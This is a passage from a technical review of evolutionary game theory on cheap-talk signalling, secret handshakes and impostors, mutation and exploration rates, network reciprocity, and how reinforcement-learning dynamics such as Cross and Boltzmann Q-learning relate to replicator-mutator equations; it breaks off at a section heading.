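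| silent defectors | conditional cooperator | 0.20 |
| silent defectors | false signaller | 0.01 |
| conditional cooperators | false signaller | 0.88 |
| conditional cooperators | silent defector | practically 0 |
| false signallers | silent defector | 0.01 |
| false signallers | conditional cooperator | practically 0 |

A lone conditional cooperator among silent defectors earns the same as everyone else, but its advantage grows as others copy it, so it takes over the population 20 times as often as a neutral mutant would. If all mutations are equally likely, however, the population cooperates only 1 per cent of the time. It consists of false signallers 94 per cent of the time, because it can leave that state only by drifting back to silent defection.

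Adding the suspicious cooperator (NDC) lets the population escape from false signalling much faster, because NDC invades false signallers as easily as conditional cooperators invade silent defectors. The population now cooperates 19 per cent of the time, although the payoffs of the other three strategies are unchanged.

### Cycling through handshakes

Wiseman and Yilankaya studied this cycle in 2001, with mutants who send a signal before each round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They proved that cooperation still occurs a positive fraction of the time as the probability of mutation approaches zero. Simulations with mutation above zero gave similar results. In a 1999 version, they found that the fraction approaches one half as mutation approaches zero. The four-strategy example above would also give one half if handshakers and impostors were equally likely to take over.

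Their simulations also showed that cooperation can last a long time. Cooperation generally did best when mutual cooperation had a much higher payoff than mutual defection and exploiting a cooperator added little. In some cases, however, a higher payoff for exploiting a cooperator increased cooperation. That can't happen in the four-strategy example, where a stronger temptation only makes impostors more likely to succeed. Rock-paper-scissors games may offer an explanation. Tkadlec and colleagues note that giving one strategy a payoff advantage in these games can make it less common.

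Wiseman and Yilankaya's model allows signalling to reduce the sender's payoff, so their result isn't purely about cheap talk. Even a small reduction changes the cycle. Suppose each signal lowers the sender's payoff by 0.05, a twentieth of the payoff from mutual cooperation. With only the three original strategies, cooperation rises from 1 to 3 per cent of the time, because false signallers now earn less than silent defectors and soon disappear. With suspicious cooperators included, the same reduction cuts cooperation from 19 to 5 per cent. Suspicious cooperators are no longer needed to displace false signallers, and the lower payoff makes it harder for a few conditional cooperators to start spreading among silent defectors.

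Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011), in *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*, varied the number of signals, which are free and initially have no meaning. A strategy specifies which signal to send and how to respond to each signal received, so there are eight strategies with two signals and 384 with six. They calculated the proportion of time a finite population spends in each state, and found that cooperative strategies benefit from more signals. Skyrms (2017), in *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, reports that with six signals a group can spend most of its time cooperating, even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He writes that the outcome of the cycle of handshakes and fakes "is a question of timing".

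A simplified version of the example shows why the number of signals affects the timing. Give each message, counting silence as one, a single honest strategy that cooperates only with users of the same message and a single impostor that always defects. If there are m messages, a population of defectors who all use one of them is open to m − 1 different handshakes. A population of honest players is open to only one impostor, because the others send the wrong message. With r = 0.2 and β = 10, the population spends this much of its time cooperating:

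| Messages | 100 players | 1,000 players |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 8% |
| 3 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 41% | 20% |
| 6 | 53% | 30% |

The larger population cooperates less because a single handshaker meets a copy of itself less often. The handshaker's chance of taking over falls roughly with the square root of the population's size, while an impostor's chance hardly changes. For any fixed number of messages, cooperation therefore disappears as the population grows without limit.

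This agrees with what happens in an infinite population without mutation. Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2018), in *Homophily, heterophily and the diversity of messages among decision-making individuals*, proved that if some players defect unconditionally under each message at the start, the replicator dynamics eliminate every kind of cooperator, however many messages there are. This includes players who cooperate only with those sending their own message, only with those sending other messages, or with everyone. Every handshake can be exploited because impostors who use it are present from the beginning. Ramazi and colleagues contrast their theorem with a simulation by Janson of a well-mixed population with four messages, in which 23 per cent of players cooperated only with their own kind and 61 per cent were defectors. They suggest that random encounters or mutation sustained those cooperators.

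The calculation also assumes that mutation produces every strategy equally often. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, replaced this with other plausible assumptions in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in a game with punishment, and got less cooperation in both. They did not study cheap talk, but there is reason to expect the same result there. A silent defector (NDD) has to change two of its three letters to become a conditional cooperator (ACD), whereas a conditional cooperator has to change only one to become a false signaller (ADD). If small changes are more common than large ones, false signallers will appear sooner than conditional cooperators. In the two-message example with 100 players, making mutation produce conditional cooperators half as often as false signallers reduces cooperation from 19 to 10 per cent.

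### Where mutation has to succeed only once

Coordination games show that much of the trouble comes from the incentive to lie. In a stag hunt, nobody gains by faking a handshake, so a successful handshake has to arise by mutation only once.

Talk helps cooperation in a well-mixed population even without mutation. In *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information* (2002), Skyrms let players send one of two meaningless signals before a stag hunt and followed the replicator dynamics from random starting points. Zollman's *Talking to Neighbors* reports the payoffs and results. Two stag hunters earned 15 each, and two hare hunters 7 each. When a stag hunter met a hare hunter, the stag hunter earned nothing and the hare hunter 8. Of 10,000 starting points, 75 per cent led to everyone hunting stag and 13 per cent to everyone hunting hare. Without signals, hunting stag earns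 more only if over half the population already does it, so about half of all starting points would lead to everyone hunting stag.

The remaining 11 per cent ended in the kind of lock-in that Schlag described. Two groups of equal size sent different signals, and each group hunted stag only with members of the other. This mixture is fully stable under the replicator dynamics.

At the other end points the signals carry no information, because everyone hunts the same animal whatever signal anyone sends. Signals matter before the population reaches those points, while some happen to be more common among stag hunters than among hare hunters. Skyrms calls this transient information, and an analysis of only the final equilibrium would miss it.

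Vyrastekova added recurring mistakes to a coordination game with many messages. After every round, all players copy whoever earned the most, except that each occasionally picks a strategy at random. Some players send one particular message and try for the better outcome with anyone who sends the same one. Others, called babblers, send messages at random and always take the same action. A babbler can send the particular message by chance and mislead a player who relies on it. With m messages, this happens on average in one of every m meetings between them, so it matters less as the number of messages grows.

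In a harsher stag hunt, hunting stag pays 4 when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, while hunting hare always pays 3. With m messages, communicating players do better than babbling hare hunters once they make up more than 3/(m + 3) of the population. This threshold is three quarters with one message, one half with three and one third with six. Vyrastekova shows that as mistakes become vanishingly rare, a population with few messages ends up at the safer but poorer outcome, and one with enough messages ends up at the better outcome. The population then stays at the better outcome almost all the time, whereas in the donation game every handshake eventually fails and another has to replace it.

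### When mutants are common

Frequent mutation produces some cooperation by itself, so testing whether selection also favours cooperation requires comparing the observed level with the level expected from mutation alone. If all eight cheap-talk strategies were equally common, players would cooperate in half of their encounters. If the population contained only silent defectors, conditional cooperators and false signallers, in equal numbers, they would cooperate in two ninths, or 22 per cent.

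The three-strategy game never gets that high in a very large population at moderate mutation rates. At r = 0.2, the replicator-mutator equation settles with cooperation in 1.6 per cent of encounters when μ = 0.01 and 13 per cent when μ = 0.1. Selection is removing cooperation at both rates, even though cooperation rises with mutation. A graph of cooperation against mutation could therefore easily give the impression that noise supports honest signalling.

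Repeated play without messages gives a very different result. Tkadlec and colleagues simulated populations of 100 and 200 players in an endlessly repeated donation game. Each player's strategy set the probability of cooperating after the partner had cooperated and the probability of cooperating after the partner had defected. When every update was a mutation, players cooperated half the time. As mutation became less frequent, cooperation fell almost to zero, rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent at a mutation rate of around 0.1, and fell again around 0.0001. Cooperation was highest at a rate of about 0.01. It was then far above the one half produced by mutation alone, so selection must have favoured it.

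Mutation helped cooperation most in hard dilemmas, where the benefit of cooperating is small relative to its cost. When mutation is very rare, this kind of reciprocity produces high cooperation only if the benefit is more than twice the cost. At intermediate mutation rates, Tkadlec and colleagues found high cooperation even when the benefit was only slightly larger than the cost.

They studied the effect using three strategies: always defect, always cooperate, and generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. In one set of runs, the benefit of cooperation was 1, the cost was 0.7 and the chance of forgiveness was 10 per cent. Players cooperated about 90 per cent of the time at mutation rates between roughly 0.025 and 0.06, but almost everyone defected at rates of 0.004 or below.

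Mutation helps cooperation in two ways in this model. Among defectors, a single generous player loses, but several do well together, and frequent mutation makes it more likely that several are present at once. Among generous players, mutation keeps a few defectors around, and generous players lose less to them than unconditional cooperators do. Without any defectors the two earn the same, so unconditional cooperators can spread by drift until defectors can easily exploit them. When Tkadlec and colleagues replaced unconditional cooperation with a second copy of always defecting, cooperation stayed high at all sufficiently low mutation rates. This supports their view that drift towards unconditional cooperation was what had made cooperation vulnerable.

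The mistakes Boyd studied in the repeated game also work by breaking ties between strategies that otherwise behave alike. Tkadlec and colleagues found that variation in behaviour can foster cooperation even when players don't pass it on, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on mutants keeping their new strategies.

Recurring mutation can also make selection favour cooperators where cooperation would otherwise be unstable. Arne Traulsen and others showed this in 2009 for a public goods game, in work that Tkadlec and colleagues summarise. Players could defect, contribute, or contribute and punish defectors. When mutation was rare, most players defected. Punishing lowered a player's own payoff, so contributors who didn't punish did better than punishers, and defectors did better than those contributors. Above a certain mutation rate, contributors who didn't punish prevailed, because mutation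 kept supplying punishers, who made defecting less profitable than contributing.

Frequent mutation can also make the level of cooperation oscillate. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) added one-way mutation, for example from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation, to the replicator equation for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They found lasting oscillations for some mutation rates and some payoff penalties for playing tit-for-tat.

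In a single donation game with cheap talk, an honest signaller cannot do better than its impostor, however many mutants appear, so mutation can help cooperation only by bringing in a new handshake sooner. More frequent mutation shortens the wait, but it also means that more impostors are already present when the next wave begins, and in a well-mixed population they can reach every cooperator at once.

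## Simulations of cheap talk on networks with exploration

On a network, an impostor can cheat only its neighbours. Players also copy only their neighbours, so those with the same strategy form clusters and mostly meet one another. Cooperators in a cluster can earn enough from each other to make up for their losses at its edge. This effect, known as network reciprocity, can sustain some cooperation in a mild dilemma even without messages.

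Zhao Song, The Anh Han and their co-authors have combined network reciprocity with cheap talk in three sets of simulations. Two keep mutation very rare, and the third, from March 2026, varies it.

### How talk helps on a grid

In the two models with very rare mutation, 40,000 players sit on a square grid whose opposite edges join. Each plays the two-stage game with its four neighbours and adds up the payoffs. On its turn to update, a player adopts a random strategy with probability 0.00001. Otherwise it picks one neighbour and copies that neighbour with the probability given by the Fermi rule, with β = 10. A time step contains 40,000 turns, one per player on average, and a run lasts 30,000 steps.

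A handshake gets started much more easily on the grid. With payoffs scaled so that b − c = 1 and a reasoning cost k of 0.1, conditional cooperators (ACD) do better than silent defectors (NDD) only if more than 10 per cent of the partners they meet are also conditional cooperators. In a large well-mixed population, a lone mutant's first few copies make up far less than that, but on the grid a single like-minded neighbour is 25 per cent of a player's partners. Two adjacent conditional cooperators each earn 1 − 4k, or 0.6, while the silent defectors around them earn nothing, so the pair almost always grows into a cluster.

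Song and colleagues found that the outcome with four strategies depended heavily on the reasoning cost, k. In a mild dilemma (r = 0.02) with k = 0, a few conditional cooperators survived alongside false signallers (ADD). Even a small reasoning cost let unconditional cooperators (ACC) take over most of the grid. False signallers died out at k ≈ 0.02 and conditional cooperators at k ≈ 0.22. By k = 0.3, only unconditional cooperators and silent defectors remained, so messages no longer affected anyone's choices.

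Allowing all eight strategies made cooperation more robust. Song and colleagues found high cooperation up to about r = 0.3, for reasoning costs up to about 0.25. With four strategies, cooperation faded quickly once r passed 0.15. The limit on the reasoning cost may arise because 1 − 4k reaches zero at k = 0.25, where a pair of conditional cooperators stops earning more than silent defectors.

At very low reasoning costs, up to seven strategies coexisted, including the paradoxical cooperator (ADC) and the conditional defector (NCD). These two look useless on their own, but they do well as neighbours because each defects against its own kind and cooperates with the other.

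### When false signallers do damage

In a harder dilemma (r = 0.2), cooperation does not rise or fall steadily with the reasoning cost k. At k = 0.02, a mixture of seven strategies sustains a fair amount of cooperation. Between about 0.08 and 0.2, Song and colleagues report a "valley" in which false signallers thrive and cooperation drops. Conditional cooperators invade silent defectors, false signallers invade conditional cooperators, and silent defectors replace false signallers because silent defectors have no reasoning cost. But the valley must end before 0.2, because false signallers die out and cooperation dominates in the run shown at k = 0.18. In the four-strategy model, false signallers disappear at about 0.16. Cooperation collapses in both models above roughly 0.25.

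Comparing the strategies two at a time helps explain this pattern. With the reasoning cost included, each of the four contests below is a donation game, but its dilemma strength may differ from r.

| Cooperator against defector | Effective dilemma strength | r = 0.02, k = 0.1 | r = 0.2, k = 0.1 | r = 0.2, k = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC against NDD | r | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| ACD against ADD | r | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
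| ACC against ADD | (r − k)/(1 + k) | below zero | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| NDC against NDD | (r + k)/(1 − k) | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

On the grid, clusters of unconditional cooperators survive against silent defectors at a dilemma strength of r = 0.02, but not at r = 0.2. In the mild dilemma, conditional cooperators should therefore be able to resist false signallers by clustering, and false signallers pose no threat to unconditional cooperators. At r = 0.2, clustering no longer protects conditional cooperators. Raising the reasoning cost k doesn't restore that protection, because false signallers bear the same cost, but it does reduce what a false signaller gains by cheating an unconditional cooperator. By k = 0.18, the game between those two is as mild as an ordinary dilemma of strength 0.02, which is consistent with false signallers disappearing at about that point.

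A moderate reasoning cost can therefore help cooperation by making lies unprofitable. Song and colleagues (2026) suggest that engineers might add a small computing charge to complex decision rules, and they call for tests of the idea. But too large a charge would also remove the honest conditional cooperators who make the handshake work.

### Changing the mutation rate

Results from the four-strategy model already suggested that mutation matters. At r = 0.02 and k = 0.1, conditional cooperators nearly went extinct but kept rebounding. Song and colleagues attributed this to the few mutants that kept appearing. They had included mutation only to limit distortions from simulating a finite population.

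Their 2026 study, written with Chen Shen and Xinyu Wang, makes the mutation rate the main variable. It uses all eight strategies and 2,500 players, again with β = 10 and runs of 30,000 steps. The players occupy a grid, a random network, or a small-world network, in which some links connect distant players. Each simulation draws r and k at random from 0 to 0.3, and μ from 0.00001 to about 0.18.

On all three networks, average cooperation peaked near μ = 0.001. Unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators and suspicious cooperators (NDC) all became most common around that rate, while silent defectors declined sharply. The peak is an average over many dilemma strengths and reasoning costs, so cooperation may peak at a different rate for some combinations.

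Mutation itself can produce only a tiny part of the cooperation at the peak, where μ = 0.001 and about one player in a thousand draws a new strategy in each step. In a population of silent defectors, half of the eight strategies would cooperate with their neighbours, so new mutants would add about 0.05 percentage points of cooperation. Nearly all the rest must come from players copying successful neighbours. At the highest μ, where players draw a random strategy about once in six updates, mutation accounts for much more.

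### Why a little mutation starts a wave

Everyone begins as a silent defector in the runs with r = 0.02 and k = 0.1 that Song and colleagues plot over time. A lone conditional cooperator on the grid incurs the reasoning cost in four encounters and gains nothing, so its total is −0.4, against 0 for its neighbours. If it updates before a neighbour copies it, it almost certainly copies one of them and disappears. There is about a 1.8 per cent chance that a neighbour copies it first, and the two adjacent conditional cooperators then start to spread.

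From that figure it is possible to estimate how long 2,500 players on a grid wait for the first successful cluster.

| Mutation rate μ | Mutations per step | Estimated wait for a cluster | What the simulations show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.025 | 18,000 steps | defection throughout |
| 0.0001 | 0.25 | 1,800 steps | large waves, far apart |
| 0.001 | 2.5 | 180 steps | large waves, closer together |
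| 0.01 | 25 | 18 steps | small, rapid fluctuations |

The estimates are rough, especially in the last row, where mutants are too common to treat one at a time, but they suggest why the peak falls where it does. A growing cluster needs about a hundred steps or fewer to cross a grid of this size. At μ = 0.0001, a cluster takes far longer to appear than to grow. At 0.001, the two times are similar. At 0.01, new mutants of every kind appear throughout the network before any cluster can fill it, and cooperation remains fragmented.

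The wait for a successful cluster also depends strongly on the reasoning cost, k. A lone conditional cooperator has a 50 per cent chance of being copied if k = 0, but only about 0.03 per cent if k = 0.2. Without a reasoning cost, even the lowest mutation rate in the table would produce a successful cluster about every 640 steps. Much of mutation's effect in these runs is therefore to overcome an obstacle that the reasoning cost creates.

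The best mutation rate may be lower in larger networks. At the same μ, 40,000 players produce 16 times as many mutants as 2,500 players do, which would cut the 18,000-step wait to about 1,100. Starting conditions also matter at low μ. The eight-strategy runs with 40,000 players began with roughly equal numbers of every strategy, and in the mild dilemma they sustained cooperation at μ = 0.00001, the rate at which the population of 2,500 stayed in defection.

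### How each wave ends

Silent defectors give way to conditional cooperators, then to unconditional cooperators, then to suspicious cooperators, and then to silent defectors again. Conditional cooperators need some luck to spread, but after that the cycle continues as long as the right mutants appear.

Conditional cooperators do worse than unconditional ones when everyone nearby signals, because both behave identically but only conditional cooperators incur the reasoning cost k. At k = 0.1, the payoff difference is 0.4 over four encounters.

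Suspicious cooperators then cooperate with each other and exploit the unconditional cooperators, who all signal. At a straight border between the two groups, with r = 0.02 and k = 0.1, a suspicious cooperator earns 3.62 and an unconditional cooperator 2.98. A silent defector there would earn only 1.02, because other silent defectors give it nothing. Suspicious cooperators are therefore much better than silent defectors at taking over a cluster of unconditional cooperators, even though silent defectors avoid the reasoning cost.

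This step depends on the network. In a well-mixed population with the same values, a rare suspicious cooperator would earn 0.92 per encounter with unconditional cooperators, who would earn almost 1 from each other. On the grid, the suspicious cooperator succeeds because it lowers the payoffs of the very players it competes with.

Suspicious cooperators have no defence against silent defectors, because both are silent. The two strategies play a donation game in which the reasoning cost is added to the cost of cooperating, which raises the dilemma strength from 0.02 to 0.13. Silent defectors therefore take over, and cooperators who use a handshake signal can then invade again.

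In snapshots of the grid at μ = 0.001, conditional cooperators form the outer layer of a cluster and face the defectors, while unconditional and suspicious cooperators are inside. The outer layer keeps silent defectors out, but it can't stop the suspicious cooperators already inside, which spread until that part of the grid collapses.

### Where the optimum disappears

In the 2026 paper, the best exploration rate was similar on three kinds of network, in all of which most players have roughly the same number of neighbours. This supports a narrower claim than the one in the abstract, which calls the best rate "universal".

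In a well-mixed population, cooperation failed completely without mutation and rose only slightly with it. This agrees with the earlier calculations for such populations. It also shows that mutation raises cooperation substantially only where there are local clusters.

Scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many neighbours and most players have few, showed the opposite pattern. Cooperation was nearly complete at the lowest mutation rates and declined steadily as mutation increased. Song and colleagues suggest that mutation disrupts the cooperative hubs, though they leave a detailed study of hubs for later. This is plausible because at μ = 0.001 each hub would draw a random strategy about 30 times in a run, and a hub that turns to defection exploits many neighbours at once and can be copied by many players.

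Work without messages supports the same conclusion. In *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks*, Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama (2017) found that scale-free networks were the most vulnerable to mutation. Mutation led cooperators and defectors to coexist on these networks, which could otherwise settle into either of two states.

Even on the grid, some conditions had no optimal mutation rate. When the dilemma was strong, cooperative clusters could not last at any rate. When the reasoning cost was high, strategies that respond to messages died out, leaving the ordinary contest between unconditional cooperators and silent defectors, and mutation did not restore cooperation. A designer would therefore have to know the network, the dilemma strength and the reasoning cost before choosing a rate. The model also gives every player the same fixed rate, though Song and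 colleagues mention evolving rates as a question for future work.

### Would exploration help players who cannot talk?

The 2026 comparisons vary the mutation rate, but players can send messages in all of them. The nine supplementary figures the paper cites break the results down by strategy on the three main networks, and by dilemma strength and reasoning cost. There is no run in which players explore but cannot talk. The peak therefore shows that mutation helps a population with cheap talk, but not how much of the benefit depends on the talk.

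Some of the benefit of a higher mutation rate might not depend on messages, because more frequent mutation could also help a population without them escape from universal defection. If the same 2,500-player grid started with only silent defectors, and each mutation were equally likely to produce a silent defector or an unconditional cooperator, two cooperators would arise side by side about once every 400 steps at μ = 0.001 and about once every 40,000 steps at μ = 0.0001. With r = 0.02, each member of the pair earns 0.94 and the defectors beside it earn 1.02, so the pair is at only a small disadvantage and could sometimes grow.

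The runs with a high reasoning cost are the closest to a control, since responses to messages die out in them. These runs show no optimum, which suggests that talk does matter. But six of the eight strategies a mutation can produce in them carry that cost, so adjacent unconditional cooperators arise only one sixteenth as often as they would with two strategies. A true control could therefore give a different result.

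The results of Ichinose and colleagues favour the view that messages are essential. The researchers concluded that mutation harms cooperation on networks whatever the payoffs, network structure or share of cooperators. A population with no cooperators has to be an exception, because mutation can only add some. The 2026 plots over time start from that state. For populations that already contain cooperators, however, the finding gives no reason to expect a peak without messages.

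Mutation can also be useful in games without messages. *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (2010) simulates a group game on a grid in which some contributors also punish defectors. If nobody defects, punishers and ordinary contributors do equally well. A mutation rate of one in a million produces occasional defectors, which give punishers an enormous advantage over ordinary contributors. The rare mutants break the tie between the two strategies, much as mistakes do in repeated games. Cheap talk and punishment both involve a strategy that responds to what others do, so Song and colleagues' result could be one case of a more general effect.

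### Honest signals on a changing network

Conditional cooperators on a grid benefit from meeting each other more often than they would by chance. Ventura (2018) studied this benefit directly in *Evolutionary Models of Language*, without mutation, using a game where the sender knows something the receiver doesn't.

Ventura uses courtship as an example. A male wants to mate whether his quality is high or low, but a female wants to mate only if his quality is high. An honest male signals only when his quality is high, while an exploiter always signals. Players take both roles in turn, and exploiters still respond to signals as receivers. If the two qualities are equally likely and each successful outcome is worth 1, the average payoffs are as follows.

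| | Partner honest | Partner exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| **Exploiter** | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Exploiters get a payoff 0.25 higher than honest signallers against either kind of partner, so honest signalling disappears when partners meet at random. Mutual honesty also gives no higher payoff than mutual exploitation, unlike in the donation game, where mutual cooperation gives more than mutual defection.

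Ventura then lets links between players form and break much faster than strategies change. If αᵢ and αⱼ are the tendencies of two types to form links, and λᵢⱼ is the rate at which links between them break, the proportion of possible links that exist settles at

pᵢⱼ = αᵢαⱼ/(αᵢαⱼ + λᵢⱼ)

Players earn only from partners they are linked to, so each payoff is multiplied by the proportion of links of that type. Honest players can then resist exploiters if 0.75 times the proportion of honest–honest links exceeds the proportion of honest–exploiter links, which means that honest–honest links have to be more than a third more common.

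Ventura estimates that some honest signalling can persist across 58 per cent of the possible link proportions, and that it completely displaces exploiters in 12.5 per cent. Ventura calculated these figures as if two conditions were independent, but both depend on the proportion of mixed links. Correcting for this changes the figures to about 65 and 6 per cent. In many of the favourable cases, the outcome still depends on the initial number of honest players.

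The result depends on links between honest players lasting longer than mixed links, and the model takes those lifetimes as given. On Song and colleagues' fixed networks, clusters instead form because players copy their neighbours, so nobody has to keep good partners or drop bad ones.

Krakauer and Pagel's 1995 paper, *Spatial Structure and the Evolution of Honest Cost-Free Signalling*, examined a case related to Ventura's, although Ventura presents population structure as neglected in models of free signals with conflicting interests. The paper describes clusters of honest players surrounded by dishonest ones. Selection could favour honesty locally even when honest players earned less on average across the whole population. Honesty did better as receiving information became more important to survival than sending it.

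### A hundred signals with a price

*The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) gives players 100 signals instead of a choice between one signal and silence. Sending a signal reduces the sender's payoff by an amount between 0 and 0.5 that is fixed for that signal, so this isn't cheap talk in the strict sense. But the signals have no built-in meaning, and the reduction doesn't depend on whether the sender is honest. Each player inherits a probability of sending each signal and a rule for responding to each one.

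The study covers three games, with 1,800 players in a well-mixed population and 1,600 on a grid. Its Prisoner's Dilemma is much harsher than those in the Song models. The payoff for mutual cooperation is 2 higher than for mutual defection, and a player gains 1 by defecting against a defector and 2 by defecting against a cooperator. These payoffs correspond to a dilemma strength between 0.5 and 1.

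Partial cooperation nevertheless survived in the well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma. Most encounters ended with one player cooperating and the other defecting, and mutual cooperation was comparatively rare. The grid raised mutual cooperation and reduced mutual defection. The pattern was similar in the snowdrift game, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. In the stag hunt, cooperation became almost complete in both kinds of population, and players settled on a narrow set of cheap signals.

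Cooperation survives in the Prisoner's Dilemma because players keep moving to new signals. If nobody sends a particular signal, a player's response to it has no effect on payoffs, so mutation leaves a mixture of cooperative and uncooperative responses in the population. The first players to use the signal can therefore find many partners willing to cooperate. As it becomes popular, players who defect against its users do better and their response spreads, so senders move to another signal. Signals were generally more common when the cooperation they attracted, minus their price, was higher, and this net return predicted their use better than price alone.

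To test the explanation, Abolhasani and colleagues wrote simplified equations that track only the frequency of each signal and the average response to it. Cooperation vanished from the Prisoner's Dilemma but not from the other two games. When they added a bonus of up to 1.4 for cooperating with users of rare signals, partial cooperation returned. That result depends largely on the size of the bonus. The advantage of defecting rises from 1 to 2 as cooperation becomes more common, so a bonus of 1.4 makes cooperation worthwhile until nearly 40 per cent of actions are cooperative. The equations show how much protection rare signals would need, but they don't derive that amount from the behaviour of individual players.

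The simulations also separate two kinds of mutation. One gradually changes which signals a player sends, and the other randomly resets ten of the player's 100 responses. Cooperation was especially common when responses mutated slowly and signals mutated at a moderate rate, because players could then discover new signals without losing the responses that made them useful. In Song and colleagues' model, a single mutation replaces the signal and both responses, so the peak near 0.001 may be a compromise between a faster rate for signals and a slower one for responses.

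## How far learning equations resemble evolution with mutation

An AI agent that learns by trial and error has a policy, a set of probabilities for choosing each action, which it adjusts according to the rewards its actions bring. Under some learning rules, these probabilities change in the same way as the shares of strategies in a population. Evolutionary results might therefore apply to such agents, even though they have no offspring and usually don't copy their neighbours.

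### One agent as a population of actions

The simplest such rule, Cross learning, reinforces whatever the agent has just done. All payoffs must lie between 0 and 1. After an agent takes an action and earns a payoff u, it moves that action's probability a fraction αu of the way towards 1, where α is a small learning rate, and reduces the other probabilities in proportion.

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, adding 1 to each payoff and dividing by 4 puts the payoffs between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.5, and α is 0.01. If it cooperates with a cooperator, it earns 0.75 and its probability of cooperating rises to 0.50375. If it defects against a cooperator, it earns 1 and its probability of cooperating falls to 0.495. Against a cooperator, either action becomes more likely after the agent takes it, but the increase is larger for defection.

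Now let x be the probability of cooperating, and let u_C and u_D be the average payoffs from cooperating and defecting. The average change in x is

x · αu_C(1 − x) − (1 − x) · αu_D x = αx(1 − x)(u_C − u_D)

In the donation game, b cancels out as before, and u_C − u_D is −c before rescaling. The agent's probability of cooperating therefore follows the replicator equation for a population, −cx(1 − x), apart from its speed. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that this kind of learning converges to the replicator dynamics as the steps become very small and frequent. In simulations from *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015), Cross learners with α = 0.001 closely followed the replicator paths in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a stag hunt and matching pennies.

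The proof covers only a fixed, finite stretch of time (Garrido-Merchán, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026). After that, chance can take the learners away from the path the equation predicts. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the solutions of the replicator equation circle forever, but real Cross learners soon leave the circle (Bauer, Alonso and colleagues, *Mutation-Bias Learning in Games*, 2024).

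Two learning agents also correspond to two populations, each of which meets only the other. In a single population, a few conditional cooperators using the secret handshake can meet one another and prosper, but a learning agent that tries conditional cooperation gains nothing until its partner happens to try it too. The closest match to a single population is self-play, in which one policy controls both players.

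### Exploration as a mutation term

Q-learning keeps an estimate, Q, of what each action is worth and moves it towards each new reward. Many Q-learners use Boltzmann exploration, which chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/η), the same rule that entropy regularisation leads to. Engineers call η the temperature. Tuyls, Verbeeck and Lenaerts (2003), in *A selection-mutation model for q-learning in multi-agent systems*, derived an equation for such agents. With time suitably rescaled, it is

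dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − F) − ηxᵢ(ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ)

where xᵢ is now the probability of action i, fᵢ its average payoff and F the agent's average payoff. The first term is the replicator equation. The second raises the probability of actions the agent seldom chooses and lowers that of its favourites, so Tuyls and colleagues compared it to mutation. Kianercy and Galstyan show in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) that with two players and two actions, the equation leads to a rest point with every probability above zero, provided η is positive.

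Learning equations only partly resemble evolution with mutation. With two actions, mutation adds μ(½ − x) to the replicator equation, while Boltzmann exploration adds ηx(1 − x) ln((1 − x)/x). Both terms push x towards one half, but their effects depend very differently on the cost of cooperating, c. The table shows how much cooperation remains in a single donation game when the three kinds of noise are set to give the same result at c = 1.

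| Cost of cooperating | Mutation, μ = 0.01 | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.01 | Boltzmann, η = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 6.7% |
| c = 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| c = 2 | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.003% |

Doubling the cost of cooperating halves the number of mutant cooperators, because selection removes them twice as fast. An epsilon-greedy agent that has learned to defect still cooperates in half of its random choices, whatever the cost. Under Boltzmann exploration, doubling the cost from 1 to 2 nearly eliminates cooperation.

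Epsilon-greedy learning doesn't follow a smooth equation of this kind, because an agent's behaviour jumps whenever its estimated value for one action overtakes its estimated value for the other. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) derives the continuous-time limit for two Q-learners of this type in a Prisoner's Dilemma and shows that it can be chaotic.

A designer can build true mutation into an agent. Bauer and colleagues modify Cross learning so that, after every round, the policy also moves a small step towards a fixed mixture of actions. They prove that this rule follows the replicator-mutator equation over any finite time as the learning rate shrinks.

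### Ordinary Q-learners do something else

Even for Boltzmann exploration, the equation of Tuyls and colleagues describes a simplified learner that updates its estimates for all actions at the same rate. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action just taken. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, show how much this difference matters in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited.

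With η = 1, the equation predicts that both agents settle at about 23 per cent cooperation within a few hundred steps, whatever the value of the discount factor γ, the weight on future rewards. When Goll and colleagues ran the actual algorithm with γ = 0, the agents settled around that level. With γ = 0.8, agents that began by cooperating 90 and 70 per cent of the time moved to almost complete cooperation and stayed there for about two million steps. Cooperation then collapsed, and the agents eventually began to oscillate indefinitely.

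The long cooperative phase came from outdated estimates. Agents that nearly always cooperate rarely try defection, so if their estimate of its value starts too low, they take a very long time to correct it. The phase did not occur when all the estimates started high. An experimenter who stopped after a million steps could have reported this temporary cooperation as stable.

Frequency-adjusted Q-learning avoids the problem by taking larger steps for actions that the agent chooses less often. Garrido-Merchán treats the equation as exact for this variant. Bauer and colleagues object that the equation's derivation rests on unproved assumptions, so the equation is not guaranteed to describe the random learning process itself.

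### Changing exploration can remove an equilibrium

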